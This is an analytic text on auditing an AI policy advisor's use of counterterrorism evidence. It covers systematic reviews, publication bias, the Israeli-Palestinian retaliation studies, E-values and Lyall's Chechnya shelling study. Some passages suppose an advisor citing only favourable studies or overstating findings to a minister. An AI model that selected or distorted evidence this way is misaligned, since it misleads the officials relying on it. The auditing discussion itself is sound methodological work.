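To detect this kind of selection, an auditor needs to know what the advisor could have cited. A systematic review helps because reviewers decide in advance which databases to search and what kinds of study to include, then report every study that qualifies. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) conducted one, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy. Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, they found seven that evaluated a counterterrorism measure with at least moderate rigour.

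Those seven studies provide little evidence about raids or curfews. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, although terrorists may have switched to other kinds of attack. Fortifying embassies did not appear to reduce attacks on diplomats, and harsher punishment for hijackers had no discernible effect. The result most relevant to repression is that terrorist attacks increased in the short run after military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986 and Israeli strikes on the Palestine Liberation Organization. The review's conclusion about whether counterterrorism programmes work in general was "we don't know".

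Even this finding changed as people repeated it. Insurance Journal quoted Gary LaFree as saying that only seven studies since 9/11 had tried to test whether government strategies work. Lum and colleagues had counted only evaluations that met a standard of rigour, and weaker ones existed. An advisor that repeated LaFree's version would give the correct number but wrongly imply that nobody had attempted other evaluations.

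Nine years later, van Um and Pisoiu found many more evaluations but not much more agreement. Researchers had concentrated on Israeli, British and American policies, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same measure because they judged it by different outcomes. One supporter of American drone strikes pointed to the number of militants killed, while critics pointed to civilian deaths, recruitment and damage to relations with Pakistan. Van Um and Pisoiu report that most scholars consider measures that infringe human rights ineffective, but their criticisms of the research also apply to that consensus, so an advisor shouldn't present it as an established effect.

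The answers in more recent reviews depend heavily on how the reviewers searched for studies. Radziszewski and Kharmats (2024), in *Government Responses to Asymmetric Threats*, reviewed 192 empirical studies of counterterrorism from 2010 to 2023 for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. About 73% used qualitative methods, mostly case studies. Only one used difference-in-differences or matching, which pairs places that had a policy with similar places that did not. Fewer than 1% of the outcomes studied concerned whether a measure's results lasted, so these studies can hardly settle whether early gains give way to backlash.

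Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, searched for randomized trials, strong quasi-experiments and systematic reviews published from 2002 to 2021. They screened 63,763 records and kept 70 studies. Their search covered any outcome, including cooperation between agencies and the attitudes of police officers, and only 14 of the studies measured terrorist incidents. Most of the 70 concerned policing and few concerned courts or prisons, so they offer limited help with a policy like internment. The review maps where evidence exists but does not estimate whether the measures work.

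The START team searched for "counterterrorism" and "CT" and considered only work in English. Researchers who study the same raids and curfews may write about "insurgency" or "repression" instead. Radziszewski and Kharmats note that counterinsurgency researchers have increasingly turned to quasi-experimental designs. An auditor should therefore search for the action, the place and the outcome as well as the name of the field.

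With a list of comparable studies, the auditor can check whether the advisor's citations are typical. Suppose 7 of the 14 studies on the list found that attacks fell, and the advisor cites five studies, all from those 7. The probability that five studies chosen at random would all have found a fall is 21 in 2,002, or about 1%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a preference for studies of urban conflicts. The advisor should then be able to state the rule it used, and the auditor can apply that rule to all 14 studies and see whether it selects the same five.

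### Results that never reach print

A systematic search can find studies that an advisor left out, but not those that researchers never published. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify the findings in about 100,000 articles published in 156 political science journals from 2010 to 2024. Among the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% of abstracts reported only null results (those not significantly different from zero), while over 90% reported at least one significant result.

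Most tests in political science have too little data to detect effects of a realistic size, so null results should be common. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 10 to 100 times as likely to enter the published record as a null one. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many hypotheses are true and how often tests detect real effects. It also combines the effects of several causes, including journals rejecting null results, researchers not submitting them, and researchers choosing which results to put in the abstract.

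This filter could create the appearance of a dispute between deterrence and backlash even if repression had no effect. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless measure. At the usual significance threshold, about 25 would find a significant fall in attacks, 25 a significant rise and 950 neither. If journals published all 50 significant results but only one in a hundred of the others, a reader would find about 60 studies, with 25 supporting deterrence, 25 backlash and 10 finding no significant effect. Repression surely has some effects, and they probably vary from place to place, but significant findings on both sides are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

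Publication bias also exaggerates the size of effects, because a small study reaches significance only if its estimate is large. An advisor that averaged every published estimate would still pass this exaggeration on to the minister. Sydes and colleagues searched five trial registries and more than 30 government and other websites in addition to academic databases, which can turn up some unpublished studies. Researchers who preregister their studies, recording their plans before seeing the results, also report null findings somewhat more often, according to Briggs and colleagues.

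Summaries can also leave out which measures had null results. LaFree and colleagues published all six results. In a short summary, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance names the three measures associated with backlash and the one associated with deterrence, but says only that "the remaining two" seemed to have no effect. An advisor working from that summary could not tell a minister which two they were.

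## Israel and the Palestinians: rival analyses of one conflict

LaFree and colleagues studied a selection of prominent British measures. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, instead tried to count everything the Israeli government did towards Palestinians between June 1987 and December 2004, from missile strikes to allowing telephone lines in refugee camps. They used software to extract who had done what to whom from 243,448 Reuters articles. Research assistants then checked the records by hand and corrected errors in about 30% of them. The final dataset contains 6,070 government actions, over 90% of them towards Palestinians.

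### What counts as repression

Dugan and Chenoweth placed each action on a seven-point scale, judged from the Palestinian point of view. Points 1 to 3 are conciliatory: full concessions such as withdrawing from a town, practical steps such as lifting a curfew, and friendly statements. Point 4 is neutral. Points 5 to 7 are repressive: hostile statements, physical coercion such as arrests and demolitions, and force that could easily kill. They also coded an action as discriminate if it singled out suspects (e.g. arresting a suspected bomb maker) and indiscriminate if it directly affected uninvolved people (e.g. putting a whole town under curfew). In an average month Israel took about 18 repressive actions and 8 conciliatory ones, and most of each kind were indiscriminate.

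This definition of repression covers more than coercion. An official's pessimistic comment and a helicopter attack each count as one repressive action. Clashes fall into the deadliest category, even though militants can start them.

Combining different actions in one figure can also hide opposite effects. Dugan and Chenoweth cite work by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, who found that suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of suicide attackers' families but rose sharply after preventive demolitions. An advisor can't answer a question about demolitions from a figure that averages both kinds with arrests and threats.

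### Attacks in the following month

The outcome is the number of Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets each month, 1,208 in all, from a separate database of press reports. The year 1993 is missing because the boxes with its records went astray. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected attacks this month) = constant + b × (actions last month) + controls.

The controls include the number of attacks in each of the previous four months. Without them, the estimated effect of a crackdown could include violence that had prompted the crackdown and would have continued anyway. Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra action multiplies expected attacks by exp(b). The table converts the published coefficients into percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

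| Period | Attacks a month | Attacks after one more repressive action | Attacks after one more conciliatory action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Intifada (uprising), 1987–93 | 7.7 | −0.2% (−2.9 to +2.6) | Rise up to about 7 actions a month, then fall |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | 3.1 | −1.1% (−4.0 to +1.9) | Rise up to about 12 actions a month, then fall |
| Second Intifada, 2000–04 | 7.8 | +2.1% (+0.5 to +3.7) | −5.3% (−9.4 to −0.9) |

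During the Second Intifada, ten more repressive actions in a month were associated with 23% more attacks the next month. Dugan and Chenoweth conclude that repression did not reduce terrorism in any period. This conclusion is too strong, because the estimates for the Oslo years don't rule out a reduction. The interval for ten more repressive actions in those years runs from 33% fewer attacks to 20% more.

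They also write that backlash is especially prominent when repression hits Palestinians in general. But in the Second Intifada, the coefficient is 0.020 for indiscriminate repression and 0.021 for discriminate repression. Only the first is statistically significant, because it is estimated more precisely. Treating this difference in significance as a real difference in effect is the dichotomania that McShane and colleagues found in language models. An advisor that repeated the contrast would tell a minister that targeted raids are safer than curfews, which these estimates don't support.

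In two of the three periods, an additional conciliatory action in a typical month went with more attacks, although according to the paper's abstract such actions are generally related to decreases in terrorism, depending on the period. For the Oslo years, the fitted curve multiplies attacks by exp(0.173c − 0.007c²), where c is the number of conciliatory actions in a month. The curve peaks at 0.173 / (2 × 0.007), or about 12 actions, and returns to its starting level only at about 25. Israel averaged ten a month in those years, and at ten the curve gives 2.8 times as many attacks as in a month with none. In the First Intifada, Israel averaged four a month, and the curve peaks at about seven.

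### The case for rewarding abstention

Dugan and Chenoweth explain the pattern with rational choice theory, in which people compare the expected value of attacking with that of abstaining. In a simplified version where values add up, attacking is worth y − pF, where y is the gain from the attack, p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty. Abstaining is worth x + qG, where x is the value of the status quo, G is a reward and q is the probability that the government delivers it.

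Suppose y = 10, p = 0.5 and F = 8, so that attacking is worth 6. If x = 4, q = 0.25 and G = 4, abstaining is worth 5. The government can reverse the ranking by raising the probability of punishment to 0.8, which cuts the value of attacking to 3.6. It can also reverse it by making its promises more believable, since abstaining is worth 7 if q rises to 0.75.

Governments usually try to stop terrorism by punishing it. Dugan and Chenoweth argue that punishment works poorly because the individual terrorist bears the penalty while much of the hoped-for gain goes to the movement, and because a suicide bomber has already accepted death. Rewards can reach the wider population that gives a militant group its recruits and money. They explain the rise in attacks at low levels of conciliation by arguing that a few gestures may look insincere, while a sustained series makes the reward credible. In their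 framework, a curfew can backfire because it makes the status quo worse for people who have never attacked anyone.

They propose adding rewards without abolishing punishment. Every month in the data had at least one repressive action, so they have no evidence about a purely conciliatory policy, a problem known as lack of overlap.

A bigger difficulty is that peace talks can produce both the gestures and the calm. In June 2003, the Israeli and Palestinian prime ministers agreed to start implementing an international peace plan, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad, two militant groups, pledged a ceasefire. Agreeing to talks is conciliatory on the seven-point scale. Attacks fell sharply that summer, but much of the fall may have come from the ceasefire rather than from anything Israel had done the month before. Talks can also increase attacks, if extremists use violence to wreck them. This is another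 possible explanation for the rising part of the Oslo curve. Controlling for past attacks doesn't remove either problem.

In *Examining the state repression-terrorism nexus*, Hsu and McDowall (2020) addressed reverse causation more directly. They used data on Israeli government actions in a model that lets repression and terrorism influence each other. They found that repression was followed by more terrorism and more deadly violence, though the result depended on how broad the repression was, whether militants were attacking civilian or government targets, and how deadly the attacks were. This makes it less likely that the backlash finding only reflects Israel's reactions to past attacks, but it doesn't rule out a hidden cause of both repression and terrorism, such as a breakdown in talks.

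### Predicting the other side's next move

Monthly totals can't show who acted first within a month. In *The Cycle of Violence?* (2008), the economists David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman therefore used daily deaths from September 2000 to January 2005 to examine whether each side was retaliating against the other. Over that period the conflict killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis. Jaeger and Paserman concluded that Israel responded to Palestinian violence but found no evidence that Palestinians responded to Israeli violence.

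Their method, vector autoregression, forecasts several series at once, each from the recent past of all of them. With two sides and one day of history, it consists of two equations:

- Israeli deaths today = a₁ + b₁ × (Palestinian deaths yesterday) + c₁ × (Israeli deaths yesterday) + error
- Palestinian deaths today = a₂ + b₂ × (Israeli deaths yesterday) + c₂ × (Palestinian deaths yesterday) + error

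The first equation describes the Palestinian reaction, because Palestinian attacks cause the Israeli deaths, and the second describes the Israeli reaction. A model with 14 lags (14 days of history) has 14 b's and 14 c's in each equation.

Series X Granger-causes series Y if the past of both series together forecasts Y better than Y's past alone. In the invented record below, 1 marks a day with an attack.

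| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Side B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a hypothetical conflict, side A tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to attack, and side B always attacks the day after A does. A's record predicts B's attacks perfectly, but B's record does not help forecast A's, so A Granger-causes B but not the reverse.

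Jaeger and Paserman found the same one-way pattern. In an early draft (2005) with seven lags, they estimated that a day with Israeli deaths raised the probability of Palestinian deaths by about 7 percentage points the next day and 8.5 points three days after that. They found no such pattern in the Palestinian reaction. William & Mary's *Jaeger research considers cycle of violence* (2005), a news item from Jaeger's university, already bases advice on this finding, suggesting that deaths on both sides might fall if the Palestinians held back.

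The published estimates are less one-sided than the conclusion. Jaeger and Paserman estimated that each Israeli death eventually led to 2.19 more Palestinian deaths, with a standard error of 1.15, and that each Palestinian death eventually led to 0.25 more Israeli deaths, with a standard error of 0.15. The first estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.7. The estimates differ greatly in size, but the statistical evidence that each is above zero is about equally strong. An advisor that wrote "Palestinians do not retaliate" would be treating an imprecise positive estimate as zero.

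### Why the studies disagree

In 2010 Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher published the opposite conclusion, that both sides retaliate. They used data through 2008 and added launches of Qassam rockets from Gaza to the measure of Palestinian violence. Qassams rarely kill, so if Israel kills five people and militants respond with ten rockets that land in fields, a count of deaths misses the retaliation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the researchers also found that when Israeli forces killed five Palestinians, the probability of Israeli deaths the next day rose by 50%. Since that result is based on deaths, the omission of rockets that miss can't fully explain the disagreement.

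Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, objected to the statistics, partly because the series might be nonstationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time. In March 2002, over 100 Israelis and nearly 250 Palestinians died, while hardly anyone died during the ceasefire of summer 2003. Someone who pools the two periods could find that deaths on one side predict deaths on the other simply because both reflect the phase of the conflict.

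Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that the standard Dickey-Fuller test had supported stationarity and that their model allowed the average level of violence to differ from year to year. They had used calendar years because they considered any choice of political turning points arbitrary. This answers only part of the objection. The test covers only one kind of nonstationarity, in which shocks never fade, so a series can pass it and still shift between calm and violent phases. Calendar years also fit these phases badly, since the 2003 ceasefire began at the end of June and collapsed in August.

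The other concern was that the model's errors were far from the bell-shaped normal distribution that the usual tests rely on. On 81% of days no Israelis were killed, but a single bombing could kill 28. Golan and Rosenblatt proposed taking the square root of the death counts, which shrinks 28 to 5.3 and leaves 1 unchanged, so a few massacres have less influence on the result.

In *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock started from Jaeger and Paserman's data and model and changed a few things at a time, which made it easier to see which choices matter. The p-value for the Palestinian reaction was 0.23 with 14 lags and 0.072 with eight, the number that standard model-selection criteria favoured.

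The number of lags matters because the test is of whether all the b's are zero together. If people retaliate within a few days, the later lags add mostly noise, and the overall signal must be stronger to reach significance. The 14-lag test statistic was 17.5. With eight lags, the same statistic would have had a p-value of about 0.025.

| | Measure of Palestinian violence | Period | Days of history | Evidence that Palestinians react |
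|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and Paserman | Israeli deaths | 2000 to January 2005 | 14 | p = 0.23 |
| Asali and colleagues, fewer lags | Israeli deaths | 2000 to January 2005 | 8 | p = 0.072 |
| Asali and colleagues, longer period | Israeli deaths | 2000 to 2007 | 14 | Not significant |
| Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher | Israeli deaths and rocket launches | 2000 to 2008 | 4 to 22, depending on the series | Reaction found |

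The longer period did not produce a reaction by itself, so the choice of outcome and the number of lags look more important. The eight-lag result has a p-value of 0.072, which is too high to support Asali and colleagues' claim that the result overturns the original conclusion. The evidence for a reaction is somewhat stronger than before, but both p-values are compatible with the same modest reaction.

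They also deleted lags whose estimates were less than one standard error from zero, and the Palestinian reaction became statistically significant. Deleting lags this way tends to make results look significant even when there is no effect. If all 14 lags were pure noise, about four would survive on average, and testing four survivors as if someone had chosen them in advance would typically give a p-value of around 0.04.

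Their better evidence comes from models that keep all 14 lags. One model designed for counts with many zeros gave a p-value of 0.011, though another such model gave 0.081. They also used the original 14-lag model to test whether the total Palestinian response differs from zero, whereas the usual test is whether any single day's response does. A small reaction spread over many days can show up in the total even if no day stands out. They estimated that each Palestinian death led to 0.094 Israeli deaths, assuming that Israel did not respond in turn, with a p-value of 0.028. If that estimate is causal, it accounts for about 300 of the roughly 1,000 Israeli deaths.

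So Palestinians probably did respond, but more weakly and less regularly than Israel. The original finding about Israel isn't certain either. The 2008 abstract describes it as robust to the level of time aggregation, but Asali and colleagues note that Israel's reaction disappears with two weekly lags, which cover the same 14 days as the daily model.

Other data suggest how much retaliation 14 daily lags would capture. *Mostly Deterred* covers 111 months of later fighting across the Gaza border and times over 16,000 Palestinian launches and 8,800 Israeli airstrikes to within five minutes. Both sides usually retaliated within 48 hours. Suicide bombings may take longer to organize, especially when checkpoints keep attackers from their targets, so no single window suits every kind of retaliation.

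None of these studies found that killing Palestinians reduced later attacks. However, Jaeger and Paserman's draft reports that Israelis died on fewer days after the army moved back into West Bank cities in 2002, though total Israeli deaths did not clearly fall. An advisor could therefore cite the same paper as evidence that retaliation is futile or that occupation has benefits.

### When both sides anticipate

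Even if researchers settled the question of Granger causality, a minister would not know what would happen if Israel stopped its raids. In the invented record above, suppose side A's row shows army raids and side B's shows militant attacks. An informer warns the army of each planned attack, but the army raids the wrong house the day before and prevents nothing. Each planned attack causes the raid that precedes it, so the raids predict the attacks perfectly, but cancelling the raids would not stop any attacks.

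Successful raids can be equally misleading. Suppose that without raids, the probability of an attack is 20% on an ordinary day and 40% on a day when the army has had a warning. The army raids only after warnings, but after every one, and each raid halves the risk. Attacks then occur on 20% of days whether or not there was a raid. Knowing whether there was a raid doesn't help to forecast attacks, so the raids look useless, although the risk on days with a warning would double without them.

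Jaeger and Paserman discuss this problem, using the example of share prices, which predict dividends because investors anticipate the dividends, not because prices cause them. They consider the problem unlikely here, partly because ineffective pre-emptive strikes would make Israeli violence predict Palestinian violence, and they found no such pattern. That argument addresses raids that fail, as when an informer leads the army to the wrong house, but not raids that prevent attacks, which would produce the absence of prediction they found.

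Their other argument is more persuasive. The number of deaths in an attack depends heavily on luck, such as how crowded a bus was or where the target of an assassination sat in the car. Comparing responses to attacks that killed many people with responses to attacks that happened to kill few would come close to an experiment. But the model also compares days with attacks to days without them, and the timing of attacks is not random.

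Asali and colleagues go further and claim to have found genuine causality. They argue that the errors in their model show no pattern over time, within or between the two equations, so omitted causes can't be distorting the estimates. The case of the useless informer shows why this doesn't follow. If the militants choose their days by coin toss, a regression of attacks on the previous day's raids fits perfectly and leaves no errors. The regression would pass the test and still get the direction of causation wrong. The test is also partly circular, because the usual fitting method makes a model's errors uncorrelated with the past deaths in its equation, whatever the true causes are. A later section treats anticipation as a formal problem.

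### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An auditor who suspects a hidden cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the observed association. A widely used measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 for medical research. It applies to a rate ratio or risk ratio (RR), where an RR of 1.5 means a 50% increase.

Suppose that repression has no effect and that a confounder, such as a secret warning, creates the whole association. Two ratios describe its strength. One, r, is how many times as common the warning is in cases with repression as in cases without it. The other, s, is how many times the warning multiplies the rate of attacks. Together they can create an apparent ratio of at most

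rs / (r + s − 1).

The E-value is the answer when r and s are equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For an RR of 1.5, E is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. A confounder could explain away the 50% increase if it were 2.37 times as common in the cases with repression and also multiplied attacks by 2.37. A confounder weaker in both respects could not, but one weaker in only one respect could if it were strong enough in the other, as with ratios of 2 and 3. Even a confounder this strong might not explain away the whole effect, because the formula describes the worst case.

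The E-value of 2.37 applies directly to the finding that Israeli deaths became 50% more likely the day after Israeli forces killed five Palestinians, if the 50% is a relative increase. E-values can also be calculated from Dugan and Chenoweth's estimates, because exp(b) is a rate ratio. For ten more repressive actions a month in the Second Intifada, the rate ratio is 1.23 and the E-value is 1.77. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the rate ratio is 1.05 and the E-value is 1.30, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

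The E-value depends on the size of the change being compared. With the same coefficient, it is 1.17 for one more repressive action and 2.41 for twenty more. An advisor could make the backlash finding look sturdy by quoting the second figure, so the auditor should ask what comparison an E-value refers to and whether it is realistic. Twenty extra actions would be a large change for a government that averaged 30 a month.

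John Ioannidis and colleagues objected more broadly in 2019 that the E-value is calculated from the estimate alone, so it contains no information about whether a strong confounder exists. They warned that researchers may report a large E-value as if it proved that their result was robust. VanderWeele and his colleagues replied that the E-value is only a starting point. It shows how strong a confounder a sceptic has to propose, and readers should use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

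Dugan and Chenoweth's model offers a way to make that judgement. With the other variables held constant, expected attacks were about three times as high in the Second Intifada as in the Oslo years, so political changes can greatly affect the number of attacks. Suppose smaller crises within the Second Intifada, such as the collapse of a round of talks, also tripled attacks. Such crises could explain away the 23% increase if they were only 1.4 times as common in the months with ten more repressive actions. That is easy to believe, since governments crack down during crises.

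## Chechnya: shelling treated as a natural experiment

If state violence strikes without regard to crises, a crisis can't explain why attacks rise or fall afterward. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, argued that Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages came close to meeting that condition. He studied the guerrilla phase of the second Chechen war, from June 2000 to December 2005. Insurgent attacks in shelled villages fell by 24% relative to similar villages that were not shelled.

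Most researchers expected violence against whole communities to provoke more insurgency, and Lyall cites a review that listed at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which it did. He found the opposite in Chechnya, but cautioned that one study was not enough to overturn the near-consensus.

He also gives a reason to distrust some of the older evidence. After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the area rose from 39 to 74 because existing bands split up when the Germans made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. The increase could be mistaken for backlash.

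### Doctrine and drunkenness

The shells came from two bases, Shali and Khankala, whose guns could reach 30 kilometres. Of the 147 settlements in range, 73 suffered at least one of the 159 strikes Lyall documented, and 74 suffered none.

Gunners at Shali fired 71% of the strikes. They practised harassment and interdiction, the military term for firing at random intervals, on random days and for varying lengths of time, without any sign of enemy movement. The aim is to make all movement risky. Lyall compares this to a lottery. He attributes most of the fire from Khankala to drunkenness and accidents, citing villagers, a Russian commander and prosecutions of soldiers who fired while drunk.

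He then checked whether the strikes looked random. They fell about equally often on each day of the week. Eight characteristics, including population, poverty, altitude and the presence of a Russian garrison, hardly predicted which villages the guns hit. The best predictor, altitude, scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

These checks are weaker than they look. The doctrine and the even spread over weekdays both concern the timing of fire, but the comparison between villages depends on where the shells landed. Gunners who want to make movement dangerous have a reason to aim near the routes fighters use. The strikes were also less evenly spread over the years than Lyall suggests. He counts 36 in the last seven months of 2000 and 16 in all of 2002, a drop from about five a month to just over one.

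The shelled villages were somewhat larger, poorer and higher in elevation, and 18% of them had a garrison, compared with 12% of the villages that weren't shelled. None of these differences was statistically significant. But with 73 villages in one group and 74 in the other, a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would reach significance only about a third of the time.

The account of Khankala may also be unreliable, because an officer who had shelled a village deliberately would have a motive to blame drink. But the result holds for each base separately, which supports Lyall's conclusion, because a hidden cause would have to influence both the gunners following doctrine at Shali and the undisciplined ones at Khankala.

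### Matching the villages and subtracting the trend

Lyall accepted that Russian commanders might have known things about the villages that he did not. He therefore paired the village hit in each strike with a similar unshelled one, matching on the eight characteristics, the number of insurgent attacks in the previous 90 days, and the number of Russian sweeps (operations in which troops sealed off a village and checked identities). For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people that the artillery hit on June 5, 2005, with Guni, a poor mountain village of 710. There were no attacks or sweeps in either village in the 90 days before the strike.

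Matching changes what the study has to assume. A working-paper version of *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* had the subtitle "Evidence from a Natural Experiment", which the published article dropped. Lyall concedes in a footnote that matching means the study is no longer a natural experiment, because a natural experiment relies on chance alone to make the groups similar. The matched comparison relies partly on the ten variables accounting for whatever made a village more likely to be shelled.

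He then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in attacks in the unshelled villages from the change in the shelled ones. Similar starting levels matter here. If attacks halve everywhere, a shelled village that starts with ten attacks has five fewer, and an unshelled village that starts with two has one fewer. The subtraction gives −5 − (−1) = −4 even though the shelling did nothing.

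Averaged over the 159 pairs, the real figures are:

| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched unshelled villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the changes is −0.51, which is 24% of 2.11. Lyall's simplest regression gives −0.516 with a standard error of 0.214, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 4% to one of about 44%. An advisor that quotes only the 24% greatly overstates the precision of the result.

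The outcome also excludes the violence of the shelling. Lyall estimates that the strikes prevented about 81 insurgent attacks and so saved about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The same strikes killed at least 265 people. The study therefore supports the claim that shelling reduced insurgent attacks, but its figures contradict the broader claim that shelling reduced violence.

Lyall calls shelling villages morally abhorrent and notes that it is a war crime under both international and Russian law. It would remain a crime even if it ended an insurgency, and its illegality is not evidence about whether it reduces insurgent attacks. An AI advisor should state the legal limits whatever it concludes about the effect.

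### Would the villages have followed the same path?

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is called parallel trends. No test can confirm this assumption, because no one can observe what would have happened in the shelled villages without the shelling.

Matching villages on recent attacks does not guarantee parallel trends. Two villages might each have had two attacks in the past 90 days, although the first usually has two and the second usually has one. If commanders shell the second village because of the recent increase, its attacks will probably fall back to one anyway while the first village's stay at two, and the method will wrongly attribute the difference to the shelling. Lyall's comparison of the matched groups covers a single 90-day window before each strike, so it shows that the groups started at the same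 level but not that they were on the same trend.

Researchers with longer records often test whether the two groups were already diverging before the policy, and treat a non-significant result as evidence of parallel trends. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined this practice in 12 papers from leading economics journals. For each paper, he calculated the slope of a steady divergence that the usual test would detect half the time. In the worst case, such a divergence would bias the result by more than the estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers reported how large a divergence its data could rule out.

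In Lyall's study, a test for diverging trends before the strikes could have missed a divergence large enough to explain most of the estimated effect. Suppose he had added an earlier 90-day window and tested for divergence between the two pre-strike windows, with the same standard error of 0.214. If attacks in the shelled villages were already falling by 0.42 more per window than in their matches, the test would miss the difference about half the time, because 0.42 is 1.96 standard errors, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. If that difference persisted for another 90 days, it would account for about four-fifths of the estimated effect.

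Discarding the analyses that fail the test can make the bias worse. When two groups are diverging, the samples that pass tend to be those in which chance has hidden the divergence. In most of the cases Roth simulated, the bias was larger among samples that passed than among all samples, sometimes more than twice as large. Even perfectly parallel earlier trends would not prove that the policy caused the effect, because another policy may start at the same time, as Roth notes in teaching slides. In Chechnya, the army might have changed its patrols around a village in the same week as the shelling. An auditor should ask for the confidence interval around the earlier divergence and compare it with the size of the claimed effect.

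### Displaced fighters and missing reports

The shelling may have moved attacks elsewhere. Lyall thought this unlikely because Chechen rebels mostly organized by village and could not predict which villages would be safe. He also compared settlements within five kilometres of a shelled village with settlements equally close to an unshelled match. Attacks fell from 1.55 to 1.43 in the first group and from 1.72 to 1.62 in the second, a difference of −0.02 between the two changes (p = 0.79).

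This gives no sign of displacement, but displacement would be hard to detect. A shelled village had about four neighbours within five kilometres. If all 0.51 missing attacks had moved to them, each neighbour would have gained only about 0.14. We can't tell from the p-value whether the data could rule out an increase that small, and the test would not detect fighters who moved further than five kilometres.

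Later work on American airstrikes in Iraq handles the problem by changing the estimand. In *Causal Inference with Spatio-temporal Data*, Papadogeorgou, Imai, Lyall and colleagues (2022) estimate how many attacks to expect across a whole area under a given pattern of strikes, which allows a strike in one place to affect attacks in another. Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Spatiotemporal causal inference with arbitrary spillover and carryover effects*. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) notes that the Iraqi strikes had effects kilometres away, so assuming no spillover would be untenable there. An effect for a whole area is also closer to what a minister wants to know, because a strike that only moves an attack to the next valley does not reduce the number of attacks.

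Missing reports could produce a false decline in attacks. Lyall compiled attacks from more than 35 sources, including newspapers, human-rights organizations, official releases and rebel websites, which reduces the influence of any one of them. But reporting may have changed after a strike. If observers recorded 80% of the attacks in a village before the shelling and 60% afterwards, with no change elsewhere, the recorded number would fall by a quarter even if the true number stayed the same, which is enough to account for Lyall's whole effect. Reporting could also have increased if a strike drew journalists and human-rights workers to the village, in which case the data would understate any decline.

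Caucasian Knot's *Chechen villages become deserted* (2005) reports that people had left dozens of mountain settlements to escape bombardment. Lyall excluded deserted villages, but partly emptied ones could remain in his data. They would have fewer witnesses, so fewer attacks might be reported even if the actual number had not changed. They would also have fewer people to shelter or join the insurgents, so the shelling could have reduced actual attacks by driving people out rather than by persuading them not to fight.

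### Revenge after the 90 days

Lyall measured attacks for 90 days because difference-in-differences becomes less reliable as other events intervene. Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) argue in *Random or Retributive?* that this period is too short. Drawing on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, they distinguish random violence from retributive violence, which punishes a community for something insurgents did.

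Souleimanov and Siroky found that after retributive violence, avengers waited at least nine months and then attacked in other areas, to avoid bringing further punishment on their own villages. After random violence, insurgents had no reason to think that an attack would bring punishment, so they struck in the same area, but only after six months or more. Souleimanov and Siroky accept that local attacks decrease in the short run, but dispute that this shows indiscriminate violence works.

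If the shelling was random, Lyall's method is credible, but his 90-day window misses delayed revenge. If some of the shelling was retributive, the case for random targeting is weaker, and revenge may also have occurred outside the villages he studied.

Lyall's original article comes closest to a reply when it considers whether grievances might burn on a "slow fuse". He modelled the time from each strike to the next insurgent attack in the village. The risk of a first attack was highest in the first two weeks and then declined, and it was 30% lower in shelled villages than in the others. This does not answer the later criticism, because the model leaves out every attack after the first. If a village had one attack in the first week and ten more in the eighth month, those ten would not count. The model also allows the risk only to rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so it could not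 show a lull followed by a second wave.

The difference could reverse the sign of the total effect. Suppose a strike prevents 0.5 attacks in the first three months, makes no difference for the next three, and then adds 0.2 attacks every three months for a year and a half. The strike would have prevented 0.5 attacks by the end of Lyall's window but caused a net increase of 0.7 by the end of the second year.

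The ethnographic evidence also has a gap, because it can establish that some people took revenge after a long delay, but not how many attacks would have happened without the violence. Lyall warned in 2009 that the stories of victims who became insurgents omit the people who considered joining and decided not to. Extending his comparison to a year or more would address that gap, but over that time the matched villages might be shelled themselves or come to differ for other reasons.

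Delayed backlash is at least plausible outside Chechnya. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* reports that civilian casualties in Afghanistan had no detectable effect on insurgent violence in the short run but increased it later.

### An effect that changes sign with the dose

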